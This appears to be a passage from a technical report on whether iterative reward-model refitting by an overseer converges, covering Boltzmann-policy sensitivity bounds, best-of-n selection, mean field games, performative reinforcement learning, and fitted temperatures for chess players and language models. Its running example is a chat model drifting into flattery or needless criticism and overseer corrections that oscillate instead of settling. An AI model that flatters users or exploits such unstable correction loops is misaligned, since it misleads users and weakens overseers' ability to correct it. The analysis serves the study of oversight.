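For a refitting loop, it is useful to compare the largest change in any reward with the policy's change in total variation distance. Nair's theorem doesn't give a good bound here because it uses the same norm on both sides. If a refit changes the rewards of a thousand responses by δ each, the ℓ₁ norm of the change is 1,000δ, so the bound on the policy's change grows with the number of responses.

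Xu proves a bound without this defect. If the rewards change by small amounts uᵢ, the Jacobian gives a change in πᵢ of λπᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū is the average of the uᵢ weighted by the policy's probabilities. An action therefore gains probability if its reward rises by more than this average. The total variation distance is a convex function of the uᵢ, so it is largest when every reward moves by the full δ, some up and the others down. Let p be the total probability of the actions whose rewards go up. Then ū = (2p − 1)δ, and the distance comes to

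2λp(1 − p)δ.

It peaks at p = ½, where it equals λδ/2. Adding up the small steps of a larger change gives, for any change of at most δ in each reward,

total variation distance ≤ (λ/2) × δ.

The worst-case effective sensitivity of a Boltzmann policy is therefore λ/2, which grows in proportion to the inverse temperature λ. The other factors in the convergence condition ε < m/L stay the same, so the bound on ε also grows in proportion to λ.

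The bound does not depend on the number of actions. A policy that gives a thousand responses probability 0.001 each is as sensitive as one that gives two responses probability ½ each, if the refit raises the rewards of 500 of the thousand and lowers those of the other 500. This matters when a correction affects a whole class of responses. For example, a penalty on flattery lowers the reward of every flattering response, so the policy changes as if they were a single action.

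*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if no value changes by more than δ, the KL divergence between the old and new Boltzmann policies is at most λ²δ²/2. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which gives the same bound as before, λδ/2. The KL bound grows with the square of λ, so halving the temperature can quadruple the KL divergence. An overseer who tracks KL divergence between successive policies should therefore expect a steeper rise as λ increases than one who tracks total variation distance.

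### One reversal at four temperatures

Suppose a reward model scores a plain answer 0.02 above a flattering one, and a refit lowers the plain answer's score by 0.02 and raises the flattering one's by 0.02. The gap goes from +0.02 to −0.02. If both answers start out equally likely, the probability of the plain answer is 1/(1 + exp(−λ × gap)). The figures below are calculated from this formula.

| λ | τ | Plain answer before | Plain answer after | Fall | Bound, λδ/2 |
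|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 1000 | 0.001 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 | nearly 1 | 10 |

The policy moves ten times as much at λ = 10 as at λ = 1, and the bound also grows tenfold. At λ = 100 the movement starts to level off, because a probability can't fall by more than 1. At λ = 1000 the bound is 10, so the overseer learns nothing from it, and the policy behaves almost like argmax.

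No reward change of the same size moves the policy further than this reversal. A direct calculation shows that if no reward changes by more than δ, a Boltzmann policy can move by at most tanh(λδ/2), where tanh is a function that is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1. The reversal moves the policy by exactly this much at all four temperatures, because it switches which answer has the higher reward while keeping the gap between them the same size. The same change applied to answers that are far apart in value would move the policy less.

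The effect of a reward change depends on its product with λ, so a value of λ has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 10. The last row of the table, λ = 1000, corresponds to the KL coefficient of 0.001 in Xu's training runs. It is not an estimate of how sensitive the trained models were, because the algorithm rescaled the rewards within each batch and nothing shows that training reached the policy in the formula.

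### Sequences of decisions

When actions have later consequences, the values in the Boltzmann formula include future rewards and future entropy bonuses. They satisfy a softened version of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[τ log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/τ)].

A log-sum-exp has replaced the maximum over the next actions. It is smooth and lies between the maximum and the maximum plus τ log k. Gao and Pavel show that its derivative with respect to each action's value is that action's Boltzmann probability. A change in the values therefore changes the log-sum-exp by a weighted average of the separate changes, which can't exceed the largest of them. The same bound holds for the ordinary maximum, so the earlier argument still works, and a change of at most δ in the rewards changes the values by at most δ/(1 − γ).

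The temperature has no effect on this step. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) makes the same observation in a related setting, where the temperature enters only when the values become probabilities. Applying the λ/2 bound at that point gives Xu's Proposition 4.7. In every situation,

total variation distance ≤ δ/(2τ(1 − γ)).

For λ = 10 and γ = 0.99, a reward change of 0.001 can move the policy by up to 0.5 in a single situation. Without later rewards, the limit would be 0.005.

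How close a task comes to this limit depends on where its paths lead. Raising every reward by δ changes the values as much as possible but leaves the policy the same. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* therefore measures a change by its span, the largest change minus the smallest. The softmax bound on total variation distance is then λ/4 times the span. In the earlier case of two paths that never meet, if rewards rise by δ on one path and fall by δ on the other, the span is 2δ/(1 − γ), and the policy has the full slope in Xu's bound when the probabilities are nearly equal. When later rewards affect both actions equally, the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears.

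### A whole response as one action

A reward model for a chat model usually scores only the finished response. The whole response can then count as one action, and the bound on the distribution of complete responses is λδ/2, whatever their length. Choosing one token at a time leads to the same policy. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that under a KL penalty, the value of a partial response is

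τ log E[exp(λ × final reward)],

where E averages over the ways in which the starting policy might complete it. If no final reward changes by more than δ, neither does this value, so λδ/2 also limits the shift in each choice of token.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) in Xu's bound comes from allowing the reward to change at every step. If a refit changes the reward for each of 500 tokens by 0.001, the total reward for the response can change by 0.5 without discounting. The whole-response bound then has δ = 0.5, so the two approaches agree once δ refers to the same total.

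Even when a bound keeps the policy's change small in each situation, the distribution of complete responses can change a lot. If the policy moves by 0.01 at each of 500 tokens, that distribution can move by up to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.99. The whole-response bound rules out such a large change when only the final score changes and λδ is small, but it may not when the reward changes at every token.

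Treating a whole sequence of events as one action gives wrong results when some of the events are random, as when a model calls a search tool whose results vary. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the model has only one possible action and then receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every policy has an expected reward of ½. Applying the KL formula to the whole sequence would raise the probability of success to 0.73 at τ = 1, although the model cannot influence the outcome. The softened Bellman equation leaves the outcome probabilities unchanged and correctly gives ½. The sequential bound is therefore the right one for an agent that uses tools.

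### Best-of-n selection

Developers can also optimize a reward without training. In best-of-n selection, a system draws n responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization, but the usual measure of that strength, KL divergence from the starting policy, grows slowly. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper limit of log n − 1 + 1/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

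The sensitivity of best-of-n to the reward has a different form, which a short calculation brings out. Suppose the starting policy produces plain responses with probability q and flattering ones with probability 1 − q, and the reward model gives all responses of a kind the same score. If plain responses score higher, the system returns one unless all n draws are flattering, so the probability is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If flattering responses score higher, it returns a plain one only when all n draws are plain, with probability qⁿ. Reversing the order therefore shifts the probability by

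1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − qⁿ.

| n | Shift at q = ½ | Shift at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.04 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | 0.63 |

The probability that best-of-n returns the higher-scoring kind of response does not depend on the size of the score difference. Best-of-4 with q = ½ returns the higher-scoring kind 94% of the time, whether it leads by 0.5 or by 0.0001. At a lead of 0.0001, a Boltzmann policy with λ = 10 would choose it barely more than half the time. For every n above 1, an arbitrarily small reward change can reverse the order and make the best-of-n policy jump, so the policy has no finite Lipschitz constant. Increasing n makes this jump larger, whereas increasing λ steepens the Boltzmann policy's continuous response to reward changes. The jump is smaller when one kind of response is rare, because best-of-n can't select a kind it hasn't drawn.

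The sharp jump depends on all responses of a kind having the same score. If scores vary smoothly within each kind, a small change in the reward model reverses the ranking only of pairs whose scores were already close, so the shift is gradual. The variation smooths the shift, as Gumbel noise does in a Boltzmann policy.

Aminian and colleagues study a variant, soft best-of-n, that makes the response gradual by design. It draws n responses as before but chooses among them with a Boltzmann policy, and ordinary best-of-n is the limit as λ goes to infinity. For n = 2, the probability of a plain response works out to

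q² + 2q(1 − q)/(1 + exp(−λ × gap)).

The slope at q = ½ and a gap of zero is λ/8 per unit of gap, half that of a full Boltzmann policy. As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the KL-penalized policy with the same λ, and the slope rises towards λ/4.

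## What a falling temperature does to a refitting loop

The bound on a Boltzmann policy turns the convergence condition ε < m/L into a limit on the inverse temperature λ. Suppose that changing the reward model's parameters by one unit changes the score of any response by at most ρ. The policy then moves by a total variation distance of at most ρλ/2. If no two outcomes in the overseer's data are more than a distance B apart, the data move by at most B times as much, so

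ε ≤ Bρλ/2.

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues therefore guarantees convergence whenever

λ < 2m/(BρL).

With m = L (as for the squared loss), B = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is λ = 20, or a temperature of 0.05. If λ doubles, the overseer must halve B or ρ, or double m/L, to keep the guarantee. For an agent that acts over many steps, later rewards can amplify the change in each situation by up to a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which lowers the limit.

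### A loop with two bad habits

Cui and Koeppl introduce their work with a game in which each member of a large crowd goes left or right and receives a penalty proportional to the number who made the same choice. An overseer can create the same situation by accident. Suppose every response from a chat model shows one of two bad habits, either flattery or needless criticism. After each round, the overseer replaces the penalty for each habit with one proportional to that habit's share of the round's responses.

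Let x be the share of flattering responses minus the share of critical ones, so x = 0.2 means a split of 60% to 40%. Let κ be the strength of the correction, so that a habit with share p receives a penalty of κp. The reward for flattery is then ahead of the reward for criticism by −κx. A Boltzmann policy with two options and a gap between their rewards produces a difference in shares of tanh(λ × gap/2), so each round replaces x by

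−tanh(λκx/2).

For small x, this is about −λκx/2. The sign is negative because the overseer penalizes the more common habit more, which makes the other habit more common in the next round. If λκ is below 2, each swing is smaller than the last and the loop settles at an even split. If λκ is above 2, a small imbalance grows until tanh levels off, and the loop then swings between x and −x, where x = tanh(λκx/2).

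The table shows x for κ = 1, starting from a 60–40 split.

| Round | λ = 1 | λ = 2.2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.29 | −0.38 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.25 | −0.55 | −0.86 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.01 | −0.29 | −0.77 | −0.95 | −1 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1 |
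| Eventually | 0 | ±0.50 | ±0.86 | ±0.96 | ±1 |

At λ = 2.2, only 10% above the threshold, the habit in the lead eventually accounts for 75% of responses. At λ = 4 it accounts for 98%, close to the complete alternation of an argmax policy. The even split is a fixed point in every column, but for λ above 2 the corrections push the loop further away after any small deviation from it.

The general limit on λ gives the same threshold, so the worst-case guarantee is tight for this loop. Suppose each flattering response counts as +1 and each critical one as −1, and the overseer fits a parameter θ to these numbers with the squared loss, so that θ equals the last round's x. Two outcomes are at most 2 apart, so B = 2. Changing θ by one unit changes each penalty by κ/2, so ρ = κ/2. With m = L, the limit 2m/(BρL) is 2/κ.

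The threshold also limits how strongly the overseer can correct at a given λ. The largest correction that lets the loop settle is κ = 2/λ, which is 0.2 at λ = 10 and 0.002 at λ = 1,000.

### Weaker corrections and slower ones

In the symmetric loop, the overseer can weaken the correction without moving the stable point, which is an even split at any strength. The strength does affect the stable point if one habit starts with an advantage. Suppose flattery scores 0.1 higher than criticism before any penalty, and λ = 100. Without a correction, 99.995% of responses are flattering. The strongest correction within the guarantee, κ = 0.02, reduces this only to 99.97%. At κ = 0.2 there is a stable point with 73% flattery, but refitting doesn't reach it, and the loop alternates between almost all flattery and almost none.

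Between these two values, the loop still settles for κ up to about 0.084, where flattery falls to 94%. At that point λκ is 8.4, more than four times the limit of 2 up to which convergence is guaranteed. The loop fails the contraction condition but still converges because the policy at the stable point is far enough from a tie to respond only about a quarter as strongly as in the worst case. A group of responders with varied preferences may also respond more gradually than a single one.

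The overseer can do better by correcting more slowly instead of more weakly. Suppose she keeps a running estimate of x, moves it a fraction s of the way towards each round's result, and bases the penalties on the estimate. In the symmetric loop, this raises the threshold from λκ = 2 to

λκ = 4/s − 2.

Moving halfway each round raises the threshold to 6, three times the original. The stable point stays where it was, so she still gets the full correction, but more slowly. In the example with λ = 100 and κ = 0.2, moving a tenth of the way each round brings flattery down to 73% and holds it there. A higher λ still requires a smaller s. With κ = 1 and λ = 100, the symmetric loop settles only if she moves less than 4% of the way each round.

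Cui and Koeppl tested a related method called fictitious play, which averages over all past rounds. When they averaged only the crowd's past behaviour and kept an exact optimizer, the left-right game did not settle, because the optimizer still sent everyone to one side every round. Any amount of regularization made this averaging work in that game. Averaging the policies worked even without regularization. Pooling comparisons from all rounds, as Wolf and colleagues did, resembles averaging the crowd's behaviour, so on this evidence it should work better with a Boltzmann policy than with an exact optimizer.

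### Temperature thresholds in mean field games

Cui and Koeppl also prove a general version of the temperature threshold. Their Theorem 2 showed that a non-constant loop with an exact optimizer is never a contraction, and Theorem 3 shows that a high enough temperature makes it one. The theorem assumes that rewards and movements change in bounded proportion to the crowd's distribution. Let K_Q be the largest change in an action's value per unit change in the crowd, and K_Ψ the largest change in the crowd per unit change in the policy. With k actions and a uniform starting policy, the loop is a contraction if

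τ > k(k − 1)K_Q K_Ψ/2.

The factor k(k − 1)/2 is 1 for two actions but 4,950 for a hundred. If the starting policy is not uniform, the threshold also grows with the square of the ratio between the policy's largest and smallest probabilities, so a 90–10 split multiplies the threshold by 81. The sharper bound λδ/2 from the previous section would remove both factors.

Theorem 4 shows that as the temperature goes to zero, the equilibria of the smoothed game become approximate equilibria, where no member of a large enough crowd can gain much by changing policy, of the original game. The temperature therefore has to be high enough for the loop to converge and low enough for the resulting equilibrium to be useful, and neither theorem guarantees that such a temperature exists.

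Cui and Koeppl's experiments show both cases. In the numerical version of the left-right game, the punishment for going right is twice that for going left at the same level of crowding. Theorem 3 guarantees convergence for temperatures above 1, and the span version of the softmax bound guarantees it above 0.75. In the experiments, they observed it at temperatures as low as about 0.7. At the exact equilibrium, two thirds of the crowd goes left, which makes the two punishments equal. At a temperature of 1, the share going left is 57% by direct calculation, so the smoothing that guarantees convergence also moves the result away from the exact equilibrium.

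A second game models an epidemic over 50 time steps. At each step, a healthy agent either practises social distancing, which lowers its reward, or goes out and risks infection. With an exact optimizer, the loop did not converge. With a Boltzmann policy at a temperature of 0.07, it converged to a plausible pattern. Agents kept their distance while infections were high, later reached a balance between the two choices, and stopped distancing near the end, when infection no longer mattered much. As the temperature fell, the loop took longer to converge, and eventually it cycled instead.

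Cui and Koeppl judged each result by its exploitability, which is how much one agent could gain by switching to its best policy while everyone else kept theirs. In the epidemic game, the best average exploitability with a uniform starting policy was about 0.281. "Prior descent", which repeatedly runs the loop and uses each resulting policy as the next starting policy, reduced this to about 0.068. It lets the policy move far from its original starting point in several moderate stages, so no stage needs a very low temperature. This may not carry over to language models, since Wolf and colleagues found it more robust to restart from the same policy each round.

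In the hardest test, taxis chose between two regions of a map and could cause traffic jams. The policy oscillated between the regions, as in the left-right game, and no tested temperature gave both convergence and good performance. Cui and Koeppl attribute this failure mainly to the uniform starting policy, which performed extremely badly because most situations in the game require a specific action. A temperature high enough to stabilize the loop kept the policy too close to the starting policy. They suggest that prior descent might help, but testing it would have taken too much computation.

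### When a higher temperature is not enough

The left-right loop becomes a contraction at a high enough temperature because the crowd changes only through the policy. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* analyses games in which the crowd also affects how each agent moves, whatever policy the agent follows. For example, a busy road slows a driver even if she keeps to the same route.

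Two quantities determine whether this effect can prevent a contraction. The first, K₁, measures how strongly an agent's next situation depends on its current situation, its action and the crowd. The second, f, is a share of the next situation's probability that is the same regardless of all three. If f = 0.2, for instance, then a fifth of the time the agent moves as if the environment had drawn its next situation from one fixed distribution. This makes differences between crowds fade over time. The paper proves that the loop's Lipschitz constant is at most

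K₁ + K₁Cλ/2 + 1 − f,

where C depends on K₁, f and how strongly the rewards vary, but not on the temperature. The middle term comes from changes in policy, and a higher temperature reduces it. The other terms remain even at λ = 0, when agents ignore their rewards and act at random. So the bound can fall below 1 only if K₁ < f, and no temperature repairs a failure of this condition.

When K₁ is below f, the temperature required for the guarantee depends heavily on K₁. If f = 0.2 and L₁, the Lipschitz constant of the rewards, is 1, the temperature must be above 7.5 when K₁ = 0.1, but only above 0.28 when K₁ = 0.01. A refitting loop could face the same problem if users change their habits in response to a model's earlier answers. The data would then keep shifting for reasons other than the policy's response to the reward, and making the policy less responsive would not stop those shifts.

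A longer task can also raise the threshold. In earlier work on games with a fixed number of steps, the available proofs require more regularization as the number of steps grows. For games in continuous time, Yan, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games*, prove that a large enough discount rate gives a condition for contraction that does not depend on the game's length. At such a rate, agents give little weight to the distant future, so errors in predicting it have little effect on what they do now.

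### Performative reinforcement learning

Mean field games model a crowd, whereas a refitting loop usually involves one system that someone retrains as its surroundings respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the theory of repeated retraining to this case, where deploying a policy changes both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between situations. The learner finds the best policy for the changed environment, deploys it, and repeats.

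They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which gives the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each situation. The learner maximizes total reward minus a quadratic penalty on the occupancy measure, which discourages it from concentrating on a few situations and actions. They prove that retraining converges if the strength of this penalty exceeds

12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ)/(1 − γ)⁴.

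Here S is the number of situations, and εᵣ and εₚ are the Lipschitz constants of the rewards and the transition probabilities with respect to the occupancy measure. The proof for supervised learning doesn't apply directly, because each change in the transition probabilities also changes which occupancy measures are possible. This proof avoids the difficulty by establishing the contraction for a related "dual" problem.

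With 10 situations, γ = 0.9, εᵣ = 0.01 and fixed transition probabilities, the required penalty is about 76,000. If no reward is above 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so with a penalty this large, reward would have almost no effect on what the learner does. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies the required penalty by 10,000. Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best policy for the environment it creates. The bound shrinks to zero as the sensitivities do, but grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁶. They expect more careful analysis to improve their bounds on this loss.

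Their experiment tests the effect of raising a Boltzmann responder's inverse temperature. A learner steers a figure across a grid, and agents called followers can take a small penalty to override its moves. After each round of retraining, the followers respond to the learner's new policy with a Boltzmann policy. The learner therefore corresponds to the overseer, and the followers to the system that optimizes against her reward model.

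With the learner's penalty strength fixed at 1, retraining failed to converge when the followers' inverse temperature λ was 200. At λ = 10, it converged only if the penalty was strong enough, and a stronger penalty made it converge faster. Multiplying these two values of λ by the 0.05 cost of overriding a move gives 10 and 0.5. In another test, where the learner took a single gradient step per round instead of optimizing fully, retraining converged with small steps and diverged with large ones, much like the case of the overseer who moves her estimate only part of the way.

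Later work extends these results but still requires regularization. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, prove convergence for problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, so the analysis doesn't have to treat every situation separately. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment adapt over several rounds and requires a penalty comparable to the original one, except for constants and how the penalty depends on the sensitivities.

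Retraining can also converge to a suboptimal policy. In a simulation in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward for an action equals the probability that the deployed policy gives it, so concentrating on one action would earn more than spreading probability evenly over all four. But under a uniform policy every action earns the same, so retraining with an entropy bonus keeps returning the uniform policy. An algorithm that accounted for the policy's effect on its own rewards reached a higher value.

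### Stability without a limit on sensitivity

Another approach is to look for a stable mixture of models, from which the learner chooses at random, instead of a single stable model. A mixture is stable in expectation if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo (2026) showed that standard online learning algorithms find stable mixtures in supervised learning, no matter how abruptly the data respond to the model. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) builds on this result.

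A loop can be close to stable in this sense while behaviour still swings between rounds, as in the left-right loop with an exact optimizer. Suppose the overseer deploys the estimates θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01 equally often. The first makes every response critical and the second makes every response flattering, so the combined data are split evenly. The best single estimate for those data, θ = 0, fits them only about 2% better than the mixture does. Using estimates closer to zero shrinks this difference and brings the mixture as close to stable as she likes, but each model she deploys still produces only flattery or only criticism.

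Mandal shows that even this weaker guarantee does not carry over fully to reinforcement learning. His algorithm always approaches what he calls local stability, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, even if the environment responds discontinuously. Local stability compares the actions available in each situation and weights each situation by how often the deployed policies visit it. A mixture can therefore pass this test even when another policy would do much better by reaching situations that the deployed policies rarely visit. Global stability rules this out, but Mandal gives an example in which no mixture comes close to it.

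For global stability, he assumes a limit on how far apart the transition probabilities can be under different policies, but not on how abruptly they change. The algorithm then gets within a distance of global stability that is proportional to that limit. If the only data are trajectories from the learner's own policies, no algorithm can avoid some shortfall of this kind, however many rounds of retraining it runs.

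## The case that more capable optimizers act like lower-temperature responders

As the inverse temperature λ rises, a refitting loop eventually loses its guarantee of convergence. This matters for future AI systems only if greater capability brings a higher λ. The evidence mixes two properties, reliability and responsiveness. Reliability is how often a system picks the option that scores higher on a task's own payoff. Responsiveness, which earlier sections called effective sensitivity, is how far behaviour moves when someone changes the payoff. Whether the loop converges depends on responsiveness, but most studies of capable agents measure reliability.

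A system that reliably gives the better answer under different reward models must change its policy when the ranking of answers changes. Suppose it gives the better of two answers at least 95% of the time, both under an old reward model and under a new one that reverses their order. It then gives the answer the old model prefers at least 95% of the time under that model and at most 5% of the time under the new one, so the total variation distance between the two policies is at least 0.9. If the error rate is at most η under both models, the distance is at least 1 − 2η, whether or not the policies have the Boltzmann form.

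If the gap between the answers goes from +0.02 to −0.02, each reward has changed by 0.02, so the effective sensitivity over that change is at least 0.9/0.02 = 45. A Boltzmann policy needs a λ of about 147 to be this reliable at that gap. The strongest form of the argument is that more capable systems can distinguish smaller differences in reward, and can do so for whatever reward their developers choose. Any system that meets both conditions must respond sharply to a refit that reverses a close ranking. Evidence about a single fixed payoff is relevant only to the first condition.

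### Quantal response and the price of information

Economists use the logit quantal response model, which is a Boltzmann policy over expected payoffs, to describe players who make mistakes. The more payoff a mistake loses, the less often a player makes it. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this way to the other players' choice probabilities. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) traces this equilibrium to McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 work. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) describes the model's parameter λ as controlling how "rational" the player is.

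For fixed payoffs, λ measures how reliably the player chooses the best action. As λ rises, the logarithm of that action's probability rises at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff, which is positive unless all actions have the same payoff. Because λ multiplies the payoffs, we can also use it to predict how the player would respond to new ones, provided λ stays the same when the payoffs change.

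In work on bounded rationality associated with Ortega and Braun, λ represents the rate at which an agent trades off expected value against information processing. Suppose an agent has a default policy π₀ and can depart from it only by processing information about which actions are better. The KL divergence from π₀ measures the information used, in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). The agent maximizes its expected value V using at most K nats.

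1. If the budget is too small for the agent to take the best action every time, the optimal policy is πᵢ = π₀ᵢ exp(λvᵢ)/Z, with λ set so that the policy uses exactly K nats.
2. Putting this policy into the definition of KL divergence gives K = λV − log Z.
3. As λ rises, log Z rises at rate V, and V rises at a rate equal to the variance of the action values under the policy. So K rises at rate V + λ × variance − V, which is λ × variance.
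4. This rate is positive for positive λ, unless all the actions tie. A larger budget therefore always goes with a larger λ.

Dividing the rate for V by the rate for K gives 1/λ, the extra reward per additional nat at the margin, so an extra unit of reward takes λ nats. If acquiring each nat reduces the agent's reward by c units, the agent stops acquiring information when 1/λ = c. Halving c therefore doubles λ. Zhao and colleagues give the reverse of this problem for a uniform default, in which the quantal response is the policy with the highest entropy that still earns a required payoff.

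For example, if two answers differ in reward by 0.5 and the default policy gives each half the time, one bit of optimization is enough to give the better answer every time.

| Budget in bits | Probability of the better answer | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.73 | 2 |
| 0.47 | 0.88 | 4 |
| 0.94 | 0.993 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.99995 | 20 |

Near the limit, a tiny increase in the budget produces a large increase in λ, although it hardly changes the expected reward.

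An agent's sensitivity also depends on whether it trades reward against information at a fixed rate or has a fixed information budget. At a fixed rate, λ stays constant when the rewards change, and the worst-case bound of λ/2 applies. With a fixed budget, λ adjusts. An agent with 0.16 bits gives the better of these two answers 73% of the time whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.0001, because λ rises from 2 to 10,000 as the gap shrinks. Reversing the order then moves its policy by 0.46, however small the change in reward, so its sensitivity is unbounded even though it is far from reliable.

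The derivation holds for any values the agent receives, so it covers responsiveness as well as reliability. But it assumes that a more capable system can use more information or faces a smaller penalty for using it, and information in this sense differs from computation. In best-of-n selection, for example, KL divergence grows much more slowly than the number of draws.

### A small change of target under strong search

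Garrabrant's 2018 post *Optimization Amplifies* illustrates the worry with a search that draws random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the result is likely to be near 0 or near 1, with roughly equal chances, and changing the target to "furthest from 0.501" makes little difference. With very many draws, the first target almost certainly gives a number near 1 and the second a number near 0.

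A draw above 0.998 is further from 0.499 than any number at the lower end. If no draw falls there, the result is equally likely to come from either end, by symmetry. With n draws, the result is therefore in the upper half with probability 1 − ½ × 0.998ⁿ, and the change of target moves this probability by 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

| Draws | Upper half, target 0.499 | Upper half, target 0.501 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
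| 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 | nearly 1 |

This is best-of-n selection with smoothly varying scores, so the response is gradual at any given n. Changing the target alters each number's score by at most 0.002, so for small n the shift is about n times the change in reward. A Boltzmann policy split evenly between two options has the same slope when λ = 2n. Strong search therefore acts like a low temperature here, and Garrabrant concludes that strong optimization pressure "amplifies and creates discontinuities".

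Unlike most of the evidence for the view, the example directly concerns a change of target. But it was constructed so that the two ends of the interval almost tie and the change reverses their order. If the first target had been 0.4, a long search would have ended near 1 both before and after a change of 0.002. The example shows that strong search can be extremely responsive, but not how often real reward models contain such near-ties.

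### Stronger chess players choose more sharply

Chess offers a large record of choices by people of known skill. Players have Elo ratings based on their game results. Masters are usually rated 2200 or above, and recent world champions around 2800. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, measured skill from the moves instead. They collected tournament games between players with nearly equal ratings, from 1600 to 2700, with at least 5,000 positions at each rating level. They had the chess program Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position. They left out the first eight turns of each game and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

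Their model relates the probability pᵢ of each move to the probability p₀ of the best one:

log(1/pᵢ) = log(1/p₀) × exp((δᵢ/s)ᶜ).

Here δᵢ is how much worse the move is than the best one, on a scale that shrinks differences when one side is well ahead. The parameter s divides this difference, as a temperature would. Regan and Haworth call it sensitivity, although a smaller s means that the player distinguishes moves more finely. The exponent c, which they call consistency, governs how well the player avoids poor moves overall. These are their results for 2006–2009:

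| Elo rating | Fitted s | Moves that match the program's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 56.3% |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 51.8% |
| 2200 | 0.120 | 48.3% |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 46.1% |
| 1800 | 0.149 | 45.4% |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 42.9% |

The trend is strong but not perfectly regular, since players rated 1900 had a slightly higher s (0.153) than those rated 1800. The values also changed little over time. For players rated 2600, s was 0.087 in both 1976–1979 and 1991–1994, and 0.089 in 2006–2009.

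Between ratings of 1600 and 2700, s falls by about half. In a level position with only two reasonable moves, one about two thirds of a pawn better than the other, the fitted model gives the better move a probability of 75% for a player rated 1600 and 86% for one rated 2700. This doesn't mean that λ doubles, because the formula is not a Boltzmann policy. Since c is around ½ at every rating, its curve is infinitely steep where two moves are exactly tied, so we can rank players by s but not by the worst-case slope.

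These results measure how reliably players choose good moves under the usual goal of chess. The values of moves differ between positions, and stronger players follow those differences better, but the goal never changes. A test of responsiveness could change the goal, for instance by making the checkmated player the winner, and compare how much strong and weak players' moves shift. Stronger players might well adapt faster, but some of their skill could also come from habits that suit only ordinary chess.

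### Estimates of λ for language models

Researchers have begun to fit the same kinds of model to language models playing simple games. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) used all 144 games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. For each game, they picked a reference action from the equilibrium structure and calculated how much more that action would earn than the alternative against an opponent who chooses at random. They then fitted λ as the slope relating this advantage to the language model's choices.

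*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) fits λ to play in a bluffing game. Each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge.

| Game | Model | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|
| 144 two-player games | Qwen2.5 (base and instruction-tuned), Llama-3.1-Instruct | 1.9–2.0 |
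| Bluffing | GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 |
| Bluffing | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 |
| Bluffing | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 |
| Bluffing | DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 |
| Bluffing | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 |

Values of λ from different games are not comparable, because λ depends on the units of the payoffs. Within the 144 games, a λ of 2 means that a model takes an action with a one-rank advantage about 88% of the time. The choices of the three models in the first row depended on payoff about twice as strongly as those of human players of the same games.

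A fourth model, GPT-OSS-120B, reasons at length before it answers. It played closest to equilibrium and had the most concentrated policy, yet its λ was in the human range. This is probably because λ measured its response to payoffs against a random opponent, whereas its choices fit a player who anticipates the opponent's move. A defender of the view can reasonably reply that GPT-OSS does optimize sharply, using a better estimate of its payoffs. But then nobody can infer λ from a system's choices without knowing what values the system assigns to its options.

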